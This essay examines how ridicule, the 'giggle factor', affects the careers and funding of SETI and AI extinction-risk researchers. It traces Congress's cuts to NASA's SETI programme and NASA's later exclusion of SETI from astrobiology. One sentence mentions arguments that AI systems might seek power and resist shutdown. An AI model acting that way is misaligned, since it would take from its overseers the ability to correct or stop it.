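# The "giggle factor": ridicule and career risk for scientists who study alien intelligence or AI catastrophe

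## What the giggle factor is and how it could harm a career

The "giggle factor" is the reflex of laughing at a research topic because of what it calls to mind, before considering its merits. Scientists who look for intelligent life beyond Earth have complained of it for decades, because their subject reminds people of flying saucers and little green men. Researchers who study whether artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity describe a similar reaction, because their subject reminds people of film robots and doomsday prophets. Some people in both fields believe they have lost money, jobs and colleagues because of this ridicule.

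The White House transcript *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) records one such laugh. On 30 March, a reporter asked Jean-Pierre whether the government would regulate AI, now that a thousand prominent people had signed a letter about its "profound risks to society and humanity". She answered soberly, pointing to a blueprint the administration had published the previous October, and the transcript marks no laughter. The reporter then quoted an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The expert had said that without an indefinite pause in AI development, "literally everyone on Earth will die". The reporter asked Jean-Pierre whether she would agree that this does not sound good. The room laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre, who remarked on his delivery. He went on, "It sounds crazy. But is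 it?" She said that a comprehensive process was in place and, after more laughter, thanked him "for the drama".

Some of the laughter was for the reporter, whose deadpan delivery was funny. But the same room had listened in silence to a question about AI risk a minute earlier, and the laughter began when somebody said aloud that everyone would die. The AI researcher David Krueger starts *Facing AI extinction* with this scene and answers the reporter's question himself, saying that the worry is not crazy. It takes several more steps for laughter like this to damage a career.

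### The subjects people laugh at

SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, traditionally means listening for artificial signals with radio telescopes. The astronomer Frank Drake conducted the first such search in 1960, observing two Sun-like stars. Astrobiology is the wider study of the origin, evolution, distribution and future of life in the universe, including microbes. Astrobiologists look for biosignatures, which are detectable signs of any kind of life, such as a gas that organisms produce. A technosignature is a detectable sign of technology. In *SETI is Part of Astrobiology*, the astronomer Jason Wright (2018) gives Earth's own technosignatures as examples: radio transmissions, industrial pollutants in the air, and probes scattered through the Solar System. SETI scientists now often also call their field "the search for technosignatures".

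Unidentified flying objects (UFOs), things people report seeing in Earth's sky, are a separate subject. The US government now calls them unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP), a change that Scientific American (2023) described as a "stigma-shedding rebranding". The stigma has only partly faded. Kluger (2026), in *America Is Finally Taking Extraterrestrials Seriously*, found politicians and scientists united in wanting to understand the sightings. Two months earlier, after the government formed a UAP Science Advisory Council, the science blog Pharyngula mocked it in *Since we’re talking about UFOs…* (2026) for chasing "the nonexistent science behind the illusory flying saucers".

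AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. AI safety is the broader field of research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm on that scale. Krueger argues that humans outcompeted other species for resources because they were cleverer, and many of those species died out, so cleverer machines could do the same to humans. He adds that people might knowingly take this risk, since many would run a system with a 99 per cent chance of making them enormously rich and a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone.

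### From a giggle to a stain

The term "giggle factor" is also used outside SETI. Stefan Michalowski, an official at the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development, used it about asteroid impacts, and *'Giggle factor' is no laughing matter to scientists* (Lyman, 2003) quotes him calling it "the biggest barrier we have". In *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* (2017), the astronomer Wright and the anthropologist Oman-Reagan extend it to plans for human settlements in space. In their account, a scientist who even mentions one of these topics has to defend its seriousness before getting to its content. Asteroids do hit the Earth, so ridicule is poor evidence that a topic is silly, though it doesn't show that the topic is sound either.

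A giggle can do lasting damage through stigma by association, which is the loss of standing that comes from a link to a discredited subject or group, whatever the quality of one's own work. The sociologist Erving Goffman observed that the spouse of a mental patient or the daughter of an ex-convict comes to share the discredit. *Dual Psychological Processes Underlying Public Stigma and the Implications for Reducing Stigma* (Reeder and Pryor, 2008) reviews experiments in which a much weaker link was enough. In one, participants who watched a man's job interview rated his qualifications lower when he sat beside an obese woman.

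Reeder and Pryor attribute such results to quick, automatic associations, which operate even in people who consciously reject them. Slower reasoning can then correct the first reaction. Participants who read about a little girl infected with HIV through a blood transfusion responded to her more warmly after 15 seconds than immediately. The delay made no difference to responses to a man or woman who abused drugs, because people disapproved on reflection too.

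These participants were reacting to bodies and illnesses, and it is a guess that people react to research proposals the same way. If they do, a grant reviewer with three weeks and a score sheet should be less swayed by the urge to laugh than a politician commenting on the spot. But as the drug-abuse result shows, the considered judgment can be negative too, and then we can't tell from the outcome alone how much the reflex contributed.

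Scientists also try, in what they say and do, to separate their field from embarrassing subjects it might be mistaken for. Sociologists call this boundary work. Thomas Gieryn introduced the term in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), where he doubted that any fixed property separates science from everything else. He argued that scientists draw the line where it helps them win authority and career opportunities, deny both to "pseudoscientists", and keep politicians out of their research. His everyday examples include decisions that directly affect careers. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research, has standards that let it fund some physicists but no psychics, and journal editors reject some manuscripts as unscientific. A SETI astronomer who scoffs at UFOs is doing boundary work, and so is an astrobiologist who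 wants SETI kept out of the programme.

In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, the philosopher Huw Price (2022) describes the extreme case as a "reputation trap", in which a topic is so disreputable that anyone who examines it with an open mind becomes disreputable too. Evidence on the topic then goes unread, regardless of its quality.

### Whose laughter matters

Wright and Oman-Reagan write that the public, politicians and colleagues often fail to take such work seriously. Each group controls something different, so ridicule from each causes a different kind of harm.

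Politicians who vote on research funding lose nothing by joking about a project and may earn a headline. They can also end a whole programme, as Congress did in 1993 with NASA's search for alien radio signals. But a joke need not lead to a cut. *Putting the 'Giggle Factor' to Rest* (Toerpe, 2014) describes a House hearing on astrobiology and SETI at which members asked about the television series *Ancient Aliens* and whether extraterrestrials like the Beatles. The committee's chairman said that finding other sentient life would be the most significant discovery in human history.

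Peers review papers and proposals, hire, and decide on tenure. Each has only a little power, but an academic has to get past dozens of them, and a reviewer who finds a topic ridiculous can give it a low score without openly mocking it. Wright and Oman-Reagan quote a warning from Albert Harrison, who studied the social side of SETI, that sociologists with a link to "little green men" "risk ridicule and professional censure". They add that a discipline may accept a scholar who studies SETI researchers but shun one who works on SETI's own questions.

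Public amusement reaches scientists mostly through the press and through politicians who play to it, since the public doesn't award grants or make hiring decisions. For example, Wright published a paper that started from the lack of any evidence for ancient technological species in the Solar System, and the *Daily Mail* covered it under the headline "Have ALIENS lived on Earth before?" But interest from outside the profession has also kept SETI going, since private donors have paid for most of the searches.

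### Four routes from laughter to harm

Scientists who are ridiculed could lose grants, have papers rejected, and be passed over for jobs and tenure. Ridicule could also keep people from entering the field.

Grants are the best-documented evidence. In *Searches for Technosignatures*, Wright (2019) counted nine grants from NASA and the NSF for actual searches since 1993, worth $4.7 million in all. The first began in 2001, so federal spending averaged about $260,000 a year over 18 years, enough to employ one or two people. Wright wrote that most SETI scientists were in effect "hobbyists" who worked out in their spare time how they would search if they had the money. He blames the lack of funding on political grandstanding, confusion with UFOs and institutional inertia at NASA. Wright is an interested party, and a count of grants doesn't explain why there was so little money. NASA has since moved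 a little, giving its first grant for the study of technosignatures in the atmospheres of distant planets in 2019. Adam Frank, the astronomer who leads that project, sees the grant in *Alien life is no joke* as the first sign that the giggle factor was waning.

A university has little reason to hire someone whose subject brings in no grant money, so a lack of funding can harm a career even if nobody on the hiring committee ridicules the subject. By Wright's count in 2019, only five people in the United States had ever earned a doctorate in the physical sciences with SETI as the main subject, and two of them were still astronomers. Five people are too few to estimate how often such careers fail, and many people with other doctorates also leave astronomy. *The Breakthrough Listen Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2019), a paper on the largest privately funded search, reported that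 many students wanted academic careers in SETI and that there were not enough openings for them without federal support.

The clearest example of a rejected paper comes from another field, cold fusion. This is the claim, widely discredited since 1989, that nuclear reactions like those in the Sun can happen at room temperature. Price says two senior Swedish physicists, Rickard Lundin and Hans Lidgren, submitted a paper proposing a mechanism for it. The journal's editors would not send the paper for review, and a preprint server, which posts papers without reviewing them, also refused it. Price thinks the topic's bad reputation was the reason. But the paper drew support from tests of a device built by an engineer with what Price calls "a somewhat chequered past", which might have put an editor off a paper on any subject.

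The effect of ridicule is hardest to detect in people who never enter the field. A failed application leaves a record, and a scientist who is denied tenure can tell a journalist about it. But if a student who likes SETI hears a supervisor joke about Martians and writes her thesis on ordinary planets instead, nobody records why. She may go on to an excellent career, and may not even think the joke influenced her choice. Interviews and surveys within the field miss her too, because they reach only people whom ridicule did not deter.

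A scientist whom ridicule keeps out of the field leaves almost no trace except missing expertise. Participants in NASA's 2018 workshop on technosignatures reported that they could not answer its questions just by pooling what experts already knew. Scientists would first need training and support to do the work. But the shortage doesn't show what caused it, and it may sustain itself. In his 2018 paper, Wright explains that a field with few scientists has few developed proposals and few advocates, so it gets little money and gains few new scientists. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) says that 25 years without federal funding had "largely destroyed" the field's research ecosystem. If so, the field could stay small long after people stop laughing at it, and its current size is weak evidence that scientists still face ridicule.

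Krueger's own history shows that other researchers' lack of concern can keep a scientist out of a subject even without ridicule. Before 2012 he knew the arguments that AI systems might seek power and resist shutdown, but he assumed that AI researchers must have good reasons for not worrying about extinction. After ten years among them, he concluded that the reasons were mainly cultural and historical.

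### What else could explain the harm

Agencies with tight budgets turn down good proposals even on subjects that nobody finds funny, so a rejection suggests ridicule only if similar topics that people don't laugh at do better. Wright and Oman-Reagan compare SETI with the search for dark matter particles, which is also speculative but is well funded and fairly uncontroversial. They conclude that SETI's trouble is mostly one of perception. The comparison is imperfect because the motions of galaxies are already evidence for dark matter, while there is no evidence yet for aliens. Wright replies that technological species certainly can arise, because humans are one. An agency may also think that SETI doesn't need its money. NASA's 2015 astrobiology strategy called traditional SETI "well-funded by private sources", which Wright disputes because the largest donor programme had spent far less than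 it pledged.

Lack of data is a more respectable reason than fear of ridicule for avoiding a subject. NASA gave this reason for UAP, saying that there are too few high-quality observations to draw scientific conclusions. Ridicule may be partly responsible for the shortage, because pilots who expect to be laughed at don't report what they see. NASA's *UAP Independent Study Team Final Report* (2023) therefore lists less stigma around reporting among the subject's needs, along with better instruments and analysis.

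SETI has found no signal in six decades. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021), written from inside the field, concedes that a literature made up mainly of "null results and false alarms" makes the search resemble a lottery ticket, worth buying only if it is cheap. To remedy this, it recommends measuring exactly what each search has ruled out, as dark matter physicists do. Wright defends the field by arguing that the search has barely begun. Telescopes have spent less than 24 hours in total on the source of the Wow! signal, the most famous candidate so far, so they could have missed a beacon that pulsed once a day.

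Finally, some colleagues simply disagree. Smithsonian Magazine quotes the Dutch astronomer Ignas Snellen, who says he has "great respect for SETI scientists" but thinks alien civilizations have no more place than divine intervention in explaining a new astrophysical phenomenon. He compares the publicity that such explanations attract to doping in sport. AI extinction risk faces a similar objection because, as Krueger admits, no safe experiment could settle whether a given system would kill everyone. A critic who makes this objection may have a good reason, but may also have found the idea ridiculous first and the reason afterwards. To tell which, one would have to see how the critic treats an equally untestable idea that doesn't remind people of a film.

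## The congressional record: how NASA's search for alien signals lost its money

Congress refused or withdrew money for NASA's SETI programme three times, for fiscal years 1979, 1982 and 1994. (An American fiscal year begins the previous October.) Each time, a senator made fun of the programme, and Wright, among others, blames political grandstanding for the lost funding. But the programme's budget grew fastest while members of the House were mocking it, so ridicule can't be the whole explanation.

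The fullest account is Stephen Garber's political history of the programme, published in 1999 and revised for NASA's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2015). The same book contains a memoir by John Billingham, the physician who started the programme at NASA's Ames Research Center in California and ran it to the end. Garber's funding figures, from NASA's Office of Space Science, add up to $56.9 million over 19 years. Billingham puts the total at just under $78 million, perhaps because he includes money that NASA's spacecraft-tracking office contributed. The table gives Garber's figures for the most important years.

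| Fiscal year | Funding ($ million) | Events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1977 | 0.40 | Design studies |
| 1978 | 0.13 | Senator Proxmire's Golden Fleece award |
| 1979 | 0.30 | Congress refuses $2 million for a search |
| 1981 | 1.90 | NASA continues the work under another heading |
| 1982 | 0 | Proxmire's ban takes effect |
| 1983 | 1.80 | Congress restores the money |
| 1990 | 4.23 | House members mock the request for 1991 |
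| 1991 | 11.50 | NASA builds the equipment |
| 1993 | 12.00 | The search begins |
| 1994 | 1.00 | Closing costs only |

### The Golden Fleece

In its fiscal 1979 budget, NASA asked for $2 million to begin an actual search, which would last seven years and cost about $16 million. Senator William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat, chaired the subcommittee that handled NASA's funding. In February 1978 he gave SETI his Golden Fleece, a monthly mock prize for wasteful federal spending. According to CAFE's *We Have Looked in the Haystack Very Little*, he argued that popular culture was largely driving the proposal. A few months later Congress refused the whole $2 million.

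Marcia Smith (1980), in *Confronting Political Realities*, argued that the award wasn't decisive, though its timing makes it look that way. Smith analysed space policy for Congress's research service and had been a consultant to NASA's SETI workshops, so she was hardly hostile to the search. She pointed out that Proxmire had given NASA a Golden Fleece in 1976 for an extension to the building that houses its Moon rocks, and Congress had funded the extension anyway. His subcommittee also kept funding the space shuttle, which he had opposed from the start.

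Smith blamed the way NASA had presented the request. Noel Hinners, who ran its space science office, thought SETI was good science and should face public scrutiny, so he gave it its own line in the budget instead of hiding it in a general category. This exposed SETI to attack before it had any defenders. The National Academy of Sciences had not written a report in its favour, because NASA had never asked for one. Many radio astronomers worried that SETI would take money from projects they cared about more, and NASA's lobbyists needed to protect the shuttle.

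The House Appropriations Committee removed only $1.4 million of the $2 million. Committee staff said they hadn't been able to find the other $600,000 in NASA's three-volume budget request. Some of SETI's supporters also read too much into this cut, taking it as a verdict on two rival plans for the search.

Billingham recalled that funding suffered because of the award, but the yearly figures only partly support this. The fall to $130,000 came in fiscal 1978, which had begun four months before the award, and spending on design then rose three years in a row. Proxmire's mockery may have helped cost NASA the new $2 million, but the work continued.

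### Keeping quiet

The work survived because NASA stopped naming it in the budget and funded it from the allocation for exobiology, an older name for astrobiology. Robert Sheaffer, a popular science writer, exposed this in "NASA Flimflams Congress", an article in *Reason*, after using the Freedom of Information Act to obtain NASA's August 1980 plan for a ten-year, $50.9 million SETI programme. NASA had told him that no such programme existed. Donald DeVincenzi, the head of exobiology, said the same when an editor at the magazine rang him. An organisation chart in the plan was later found to list DeVincenzi as "SETI Program Scientist".

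Sheaffer had written a book about UFOs, but he didn't laugh at SETI. He thought that most scientists at least moderately favoured it and that NASA's approach was technically defensible. He objected that NASA had gone ahead in secret after Congress said no.

Proxmire made the same objection in the Senate on 30 July 1981, when he proposed to ban NASA from spending anything on SETI. He gave the same figure, $50.9 million, though nothing shows that he took it from the article. *Letters* (1982), in Cosmic Search, a magazine for SETI enthusiasts, reprinted his speech from the Congressional Record. Proxmire opened with jokes, saying that anyone looking for intelligence should start in Washington and that he had wanted NASA to postpone the project for "a few million light-years" (a light-year is a unit of distance).

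In the rest of the speech, he argued that the country could not afford SETI while it was struggling to cut spending. He added that any message might have taken over a million years to arrive, by which time its senders could be extinct, and that there was "an excellent chance" that there was nobody to hear. For the last point he relied on Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University. Tipler had argued in the magazine *Physics Today* that any civilization capable of interstellar radio would also develop interstellar travel, and so would already be in our solar system. Because none is here, he concluded that no such civilization exists.

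Tipler's reasoning can be disputed. Bernard Oliver, the engineer who became Billingham's deputy, replied that travel between stars takes so much energy that even an advanced civilization might not attempt it, whereas radio takes little. The editors of *Cosmic Search* suggested that aliens with a senator like Proxmire would never have launched their probes. Still, Proxmire was citing a scientist's published argument, so he would have had a case even without the jokes.

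The two senators handling the bill accepted the amendment at once, and one of them, the Utah Republican Jake Garn, joined in the joke about Washington. NASA's low profile had given SETI about three more years, but it also let Proxmire say that NASA was ignoring a decision of Congress, a more serious charge than silliness. Officials had also been denying the programme, which made it hard to recruit supporters for it.

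### How Proxmire changed his mind

SETI received nothing for fiscal 1982, and Billingham drew up a plan for closing the program down. Hans Mark, who had backed SETI as director of Ames, was by then NASA's deputy administrator. He called a meeting of officials and leading scientists, who decided to put SETI back in the budget request for 1983. The astronomer Carl Sagan met Proxmire and convinced him that the research had scientific merit. Proxmire agreed not to oppose it again, and Congress restored the money.

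In 1982 SETI also gained the scientific backing that Smith had found missing. Sagan published a petition for it in the journal *Science*, signed by 70 scientists, seven of them Nobel laureates, and the Academy's ten-yearly survey of astronomy recommended the search. This happened at about the time that Sagan won Proxmire over, so it's hard to say whether his visit or the scientific backing mattered more. But Proxmire gave way to argument after ridiculing the search for three years, so a politician's public scorn was not always permanent.

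### Mockery and a growing budget

For the rest of the 1980s SETI got between $1.5 million and $2.4 million a year, under the name Microwave Observing Project. Opposition returned in 1990, when the first Bush administration asked for $12 million for 1991 so that NASA could build the full system. Congressman Ronald Machtley objected to spending money "on curiosity" during a deficit. Silvio Conte said he didn't want to spend millions looking for aliens when a supermarket tabloid with reports of them cost 75 cents. Garber takes both remarks from the magazine of the Planetary Society, which Sagan co-founded and which also paid for SETI research. Congress then approved $11.5 million, 96 per cent of the request and nearly three times the previous year's budget.

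Two years later the House went further and passed an amendment removing the $13.5 million proposed for the programme in 1993. Its sponsor, the Tennessee Republican John Duncan, called the programme a "ridiculous luxury" on 29 April 1992 and reminded members that the Associated Press had described it as "a search for space aliens". In *NASA Search For Extraterrestrials Faces Uncertain Funding Future*, Veggeberg reported that congressional staff said SETI's problem was the "giggle factor", meaning that representatives could easily get their names in print by linking it to little green men and flying saucers. He noted that SETI came under attack almost every year although it took only a tenth of one per cent of NASA's $15 billion budget.

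Duncan had amended an authorization bill, which permits an agency to spend money, but the appropriations committees supply that money. The House committee also tried to cancel SETI, but its Senate counterpart saved the programme, which got $12 million. Garn, who had flown on the space shuttle in 1985, helped save it, talking eloquently about extraterrestrials and his religious beliefs.

### A new name

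In 1992 the Microwave Observing Project became the High Resolution Microwave Survey, and NASA moved it from its life sciences division to the division that explores the solar system. Garber says NASA did this in response to political pressure, while Billingham says Congress ordered the name change. The new name didn't mention aliens and sounded like routine radio astronomy.

The new name did not hide the survey's purpose. Journalists still explained to readers what the survey was for, and a politician could simply quote them, as Duncan had done. Even the programme's managers, Coulter, Klein and colleagues, titled their paper *Searching for Intelligent Life in the Universe*, with the technical name after it. When Bryan moved to abolish the programme the following year, his amendment referred to it by its new name.

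NASA also undermined its own discretion by publicizing the launch. It chose to start the search on 12 October 1992, the 500th anniversary of Columbus's arrival in America, and invited reporters to ceremonies at the telescopes in Puerto Rico and California. In an extract published by KQED from her biography of the SETI astronomer Jill Tarter, Sarah Scoles suggests that Senator Richard Bryan, a Nevada Democrat, may have learned of the launch from a *New York Times* article. At a hearing on the next budget, Bryan told NASA's head, Daniel Goldin, that something in it "doesn't pass the smell test". Tarter, watching on television, knew that he meant SETI.

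The search also lost some allies when it moved to a new division. Planetary scientists complained that it hadn't brought its own money, and one of the historians Garber consulted said that some planetary scientists didn't want to be tainted by SETI's problems. SETI had no large industry behind it, and its strongest appeal to voters was the chance of finding somebody out there. A title like High Resolution Microwave Survey left that out, which probably hurt the search further.

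### September 1993

On 22 September 1993, when the search had been running for less than a year, Bryan proposed to end it. According to Billingham, Bryan cited the deficit and said that the same money would build 150 houses in Nevada. Three senators, Barbara Mikulski, Phil Gramm and Jay Rockefeller, made what the American Institute of Physics' *Senate Action on SSC, NSF, NASA* (1993) called "rather impassioned speeches" in SETI's defence, but they lost by 77 votes to 23. The sum at stake was $12.3 million in a bill worth $87 billion. House and Senate negotiators accepted the cut and left $1 million to shut the programme down.

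Bryan made his famous jokes after he had won the vote, so they can't have swayed it, though people often cite them as proof that ridicule killed the programme. They show what he thought would look good in the newspapers. Garber quotes his press release, in which he hoped for an end to "Martian-hunting season at the taxpayer's expense". Nextgov's *Congress Is Quietly Nudging NASA to Look for Aliens* (2018) quotes him as saying after the bill passed that "The Great Martian Chase may finally come to an end".

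### What ridicule can and can't explain

Bryan's stated reason was the deficit, which was a real concern in Congress. That autumn Congress also cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in Texas that had nothing to do with aliens. President Clinton's science adviser, John Gibbons, told Physics Today that the forces set on reducing the deficit had been "just unstoppable". But cancelling SETI barely reduced the deficit, and the senators who voted to cancel it knew the figures. Reason's *E.T., Phone Earth* says that Congress was looking for "token budget cuts", which seems about right.

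The Senate's debate over NASA's planned space station, held the day before the SETI vote, helps explain why token cuts were attractive. The Senate bill set aside $1.9 billion for the station. Senator Pete Domenici, a prominent advocate of budget cuts, defended it, saying that wanting cuts didn't oblige anyone to accept every cut proposed (Congressional Record, 1993). He hoped that senators on his side would instead "pick a program or two" to remove from the bill. Howard Metzenbaum called the station a jobs programme and asked colleagues who preached thrift whether they had no shame. William Cohen then listed scientific societies that opposed the station, including those of the cancer researchers and crystallographers it was supposed to help.

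The station survived by 59 votes to 40. Since only 23 senators voted for SETI, at least 36 of the station's supporters voted the next day to abolish a programme that cost less than a hundredth as much. Ridicule might explain some of the difference, but the two programmes also spent their money in very different places. Aerospace companies with workers in many states lobbied for the station. SETI's engineers built much of their own equipment, so the programme had few contractors, and most of its jobs were at two NASA centres in California. Because it employed few people, the programme cost little, but few members of Congress had anything to lose by cutting it.

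NASA could do little to help. The space station had survived in the House that summer by a single vote, the agency was fighting to keep a new rocket motor, and the Hubble Space Telescope was in orbit with a misshapen mirror. Goldin publicly supported SETI, but in Garber's judgement he had little political capital left for it. No scientific community regarded the search as its own either, because it used radio astronomy to answer a question about biology. In its 1991 survey of astronomy, the Academy had called the subject exciting but asked for especially careful review because it was speculative.

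The U.S. Senate's voting list includes two useful comparisons with the SETI vote. On 23 September, the day after that vote, the Senate refused to set aside another of Bryan's amendments, this one against price supports for wool and mohair. He was evidently looking for small items to cut rather than targeting SETI in particular, although mohair subsidies are also easy to mock. A week later the Senate refused to set aside a proposal to end work on a gas-cooled nuclear reactor, so a research programme did not have to be easy to mock to be at risk that month.

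Ridicule does help explain why politicians noticed SETI. Members of Congress did not attack most NASA budget items of similar size year after year. The staff who spoke to Veggeberg said members went after SETI because joking about aliens got them into the papers. The giggle factor probably made SETI a target, and it lost so heavily to a determined opponent because it had few allies in Congress. If its work had been spread over 30 states, the same jokes might have done it little harm.

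This is a judgement about likely causes. The record shows who proposed each cut, what they said, how much money was involved and how the Senate voted, but it can't establish anyone's motives. Senators who privately thought the search absurd would still have found it more respectable to talk about the deficit. Others may have had no opinion of SETI and welcomed an easy chance to vote for thrift.

Garber's interviews don't fill this gap, since he spoke mainly to people who had worked on the programme. Its manager, Gary Coulter, told him that every opponent he had known who listened to the case for SETI became at least neutral. Bryan wouldn't listen to it. Tarter said that she and her colleagues had tried for more than a year to meet him, and that when his office finally called, at the last minute, nobody from NASA was free. His reluctance is consistent with contempt, but a senator who had already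 decided to cut the programme for budgetary reasons would also have had little need for a briefing.

Kevin Kelly, a former Senate aide and the only critic from Congress whom Garber interviewed, thought that SETI was too narrow and that only the elitist people who worked on it supported it. He didn't base his complaint on aliens, and he also believed that the programme's educational value alone justified it.

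### Were UFOs to blame?

Adam Frank argues that the politicians' scorn came from UFO culture, which had made talk of aliens disreputable. The evidence for this is strongest for the early 1990s. The supermarket tabloids Conte mentioned were full of UFO stories, and Veggeberg's sources mentioned flying saucers. Garber also traces the giggle factor to the popular press, which lumped SETI with UFOs and little green men.

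Frank's explanation works less well for Proxmire, whose attacks did the first damage. He didn't mention UFOs in his 1981 speech, and the most substantial part of it, Tipler's argument, even depends on there being no alien visitors. Proxmire's 1978 complaint about popular culture is closer to what Frank has in mind, since *Star Wars* and *Close Encounters of the Third Kind* had both come out the year before. But only the second film is about UFOs, and suspecting NASA of chasing a film craze is not quite the same as linking SETI to people who report saucers.

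Bryan's talk of Martians has a source older than UFOs. In 1919, nearly three decades before the first flying saucer reports, the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi caused a public stir by investigating whether some odd signals came from Mars. Listening for aliens could evidently excite newspapers without UFOs. UFO reports probably added to the ridicule and gave politicians more material, but politicians had other sources, and Proxmire offered arguments as well as ridicule.

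### Private money

Closing the programme took six months. In 1990 about 140 people were working on SETI at Ames and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, NASA's other centre for the search. Billingham wrote a termination plan, his second, and had to end the contracts and break up the team. NASA later left SETI out of its calls for research proposals.

Some of the staff moved to the SETI Institute, a non-profit organisation in California that had been a NASA contractor since the 1980s. Billingham went there too, as The Scientist's *Private Money Keeps Hunt for ETs Alive* reported. Oliver, a former head of research at Hewlett-Packard, raised money from rich acquaintances in Silicon Valley. The donors included Hewlett-Packard's founders, William Hewlett and David Packard, as well as Gordon Moore of Intel and Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. They gave the Institute $7.5 million, enough to run until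 June 1995, and NASA lent it the equipment.

The Institute called the revived search Project Phoenix. It began observing in Australia in February 1995 and had examined about 800 nearby stars by the time it ended in March 2004. Kelly saw the project as proof that SETI's supporters had been wrong to say nobody would do the work if Congress didn't pay for it. But the donors paid for only one of NASA's two planned searches, the close study of selected stars. The other, a less sensitive scan of the whole sky, ended when the federal funding did.

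Private funding was also unreliable. In 2001 Allen gave $25 million towards a purpose-built telescope that was to have 350 dishes. The Institute raised another $25 million but could build only 42 dishes, which started work in 2007. Running them and analysing the results cost about $2.5 million a year. In April 2011 the Institute had to switch the telescope off after the National Science Foundation and the state of California cut their contributions to the observatory. Observations resumed that December, after a public appeal raised $200,000 and the Air Force paid for some use of the dishes. KUNC's *If E.T. Phones, Will We Hear?* (2011) reported during the shutdown that since 1993 Tarter and her colleagues had spent almost as much time looking for money as looking for aliens.

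## Funding documents: how astrobiology set itself apart from SETI

While Tarter and her colleagues were looking for donors, NASA was building up the neighbouring field of astrobiology. By 2015 it was spending more than $50 million a year on astrobiology, and in its calls for proposals it told SETI scientists not to apply. A famous biologist had once ridiculed astrobiology too.

### When microbes were the joke

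George Gaylord Simpson was a palaeontologist and one of the most influential evolutionary theorists of his time. Writing in *Science* in 1964, he put the word "science" in quotation marks when he applied it to exobiology, because the field "has yet to demonstrate that its subject matter exists". According to *Introduction: Wallace, Simpson, and the irresistible charm of evolution*, he used the paper to mock the people who were creating the field, such as Joshua Lederberg and Melvin Calvin, who both already had Nobel Prizes.

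In *Astrobiology*, a 2005 review article for astronomers, Chyba and Hand gave two replies. One was that physicists and astronomers often look for things that may not exist. Astronomers studied black holes for decades before they had compelling evidence for them, and physicists were still looking for the Higgs boson and for proton decay. Physicists have since found the Higgs boson but have never seen a proton decay, and they don't regard either search as silly. The comparison makes astrobiology look slightly stronger than it is, because a well-tested theory predicted the Higgs boson, and no such theory predicts how common life is.

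Chyba and Hand also replied that astrobiology isn't only about aliens. NASA's Astrobiology Institute defined it as "the study of the living universe", which includes the Earth. This answers Simpson's complaint, but partly by broadening the term. When Laurence Lafleur apparently coined it in 1941, he meant life elsewhere than on Earth. The wider definition was also practical, because a biologist who studied bacteria in boiling springs could call the work astrobiology and publish results every year, whether or not aliens exist. SETI scientists had no such work to fall back on. Chyba worked at the SETI Institute, and he and Hand still counted the search for alien technology as one of astrobiology's three ways of looking for life.

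Despite Simpson's mockery of exobiology, NASA sent two Viking landers to Mars, where they tested the soil for microbes in 1976. One experiment gave a positive result, but another instrument found no organic molecules. The head of the biology team thought that, without that second finding, the result would almost certainly have been accepted as evidence of life. The mission was disappointing, but it still gave scientists results to work on, and they argued about the chemistry for decades.

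### Respectability after 1995

NASA adopted the word "astrobiology" in 1995, the year astronomers found the first planet orbiting a Sun-like star outside our solar system. In August 1996 a team led by NASA scientists announced possible traces of fossil microbes in a Martian meteorite from Antarctica, and President Clinton spoke about it on television. Bryan had made fun of "Martian-hunting" three years earlier, but this claim was about microbes, and other laboratories could examine the rock. Although most specialists came to doubt the claim, it helped to raise the field's standing, and NASA founded its Astrobiology Institute in 1998.

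The Space Review attributed astrobiology's growth to a better understanding of life in extreme places on Earth, of potentially habitable worlds such as Europa, Enceladus and Titan, and of planets around other stars. Astronomers now know of more than 6,000 such planets, according to *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026).

By 2015 a NASA official could predict the discovery of alien life without embarrassing the agency. That April, the *Washington Post* reported in a headline that NASA's top scientist was "sure" of finding signs of alien life within a decade. The House Science Committee (2015) cited the headline in a document prepared for its September hearing on astrobiology. The day before the hearing, NASA announced evidence of flowing water on Mars.

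Almost 200 astrobiologists helped NASA set the field's goals in the strategy it published that year. The six topics they chose include non-living sources of organic compounds, the origin of large biological molecules, early life, and how life and its environment evolve together. A scientist could spend a career on most of these topics without searching for alien life.

### What NASA wrote about SETI

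NASA did not exclude SETI immediately or consistently. Tarter, Rummel and colleagues (2018) went through NASA's astrobiology plans and grant calls year by year in *Three Versions of the Third Law*. They argue for including SETI, but they reproduce NASA's wording, so their history is easy to check. Wright describes the changes of 2019, and Margot (2026) describes those of 2020 and 2022 in *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches*, an account of a radio search at the University of California, Los Angeles.

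| Year | Document | What NASA did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1998 | Astrobiology roadmap | Left out signs of technology |
| 2003 | Roadmap | Asked for ways to detect distant technological civilizations |
| 2008 | Roadmap | Repeated this and added technology to its objectives |
| 2010–2011 | Grant calls | Invited proposals on planets that may harbour intelligent life |
| 2013–2016 | Grant calls | Excluded the same proposals |
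| 2015 | Astrobiology strategy | Declared traditional SETI outside astrobiology |
| 2017 | Grant call | Kept the exclusion but admitted non-radio technosignatures |
| 2019 | Amended calls | Invited technosignature proposals, with radio still excluded from one programme |
| 2020 | Exoplanet call | Accepted technosignature proposals |
| 2022 | Exoplanet call | Accepted them only if they focused on exoplanet science |

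In its 2010 and 2011 calls for proposals, NASA wrote that proposals to identify signals from planets that might harbour intelligent life "are also solicited". In the next call, in 2013, it kept most of the sentence but changed the ending to "are not solicited at this time". The new wording gave no reason. NASA repeated "at this time" every year until 2017, although the phrase makes the exclusion sound like a temporary matter of budgets or priorities.

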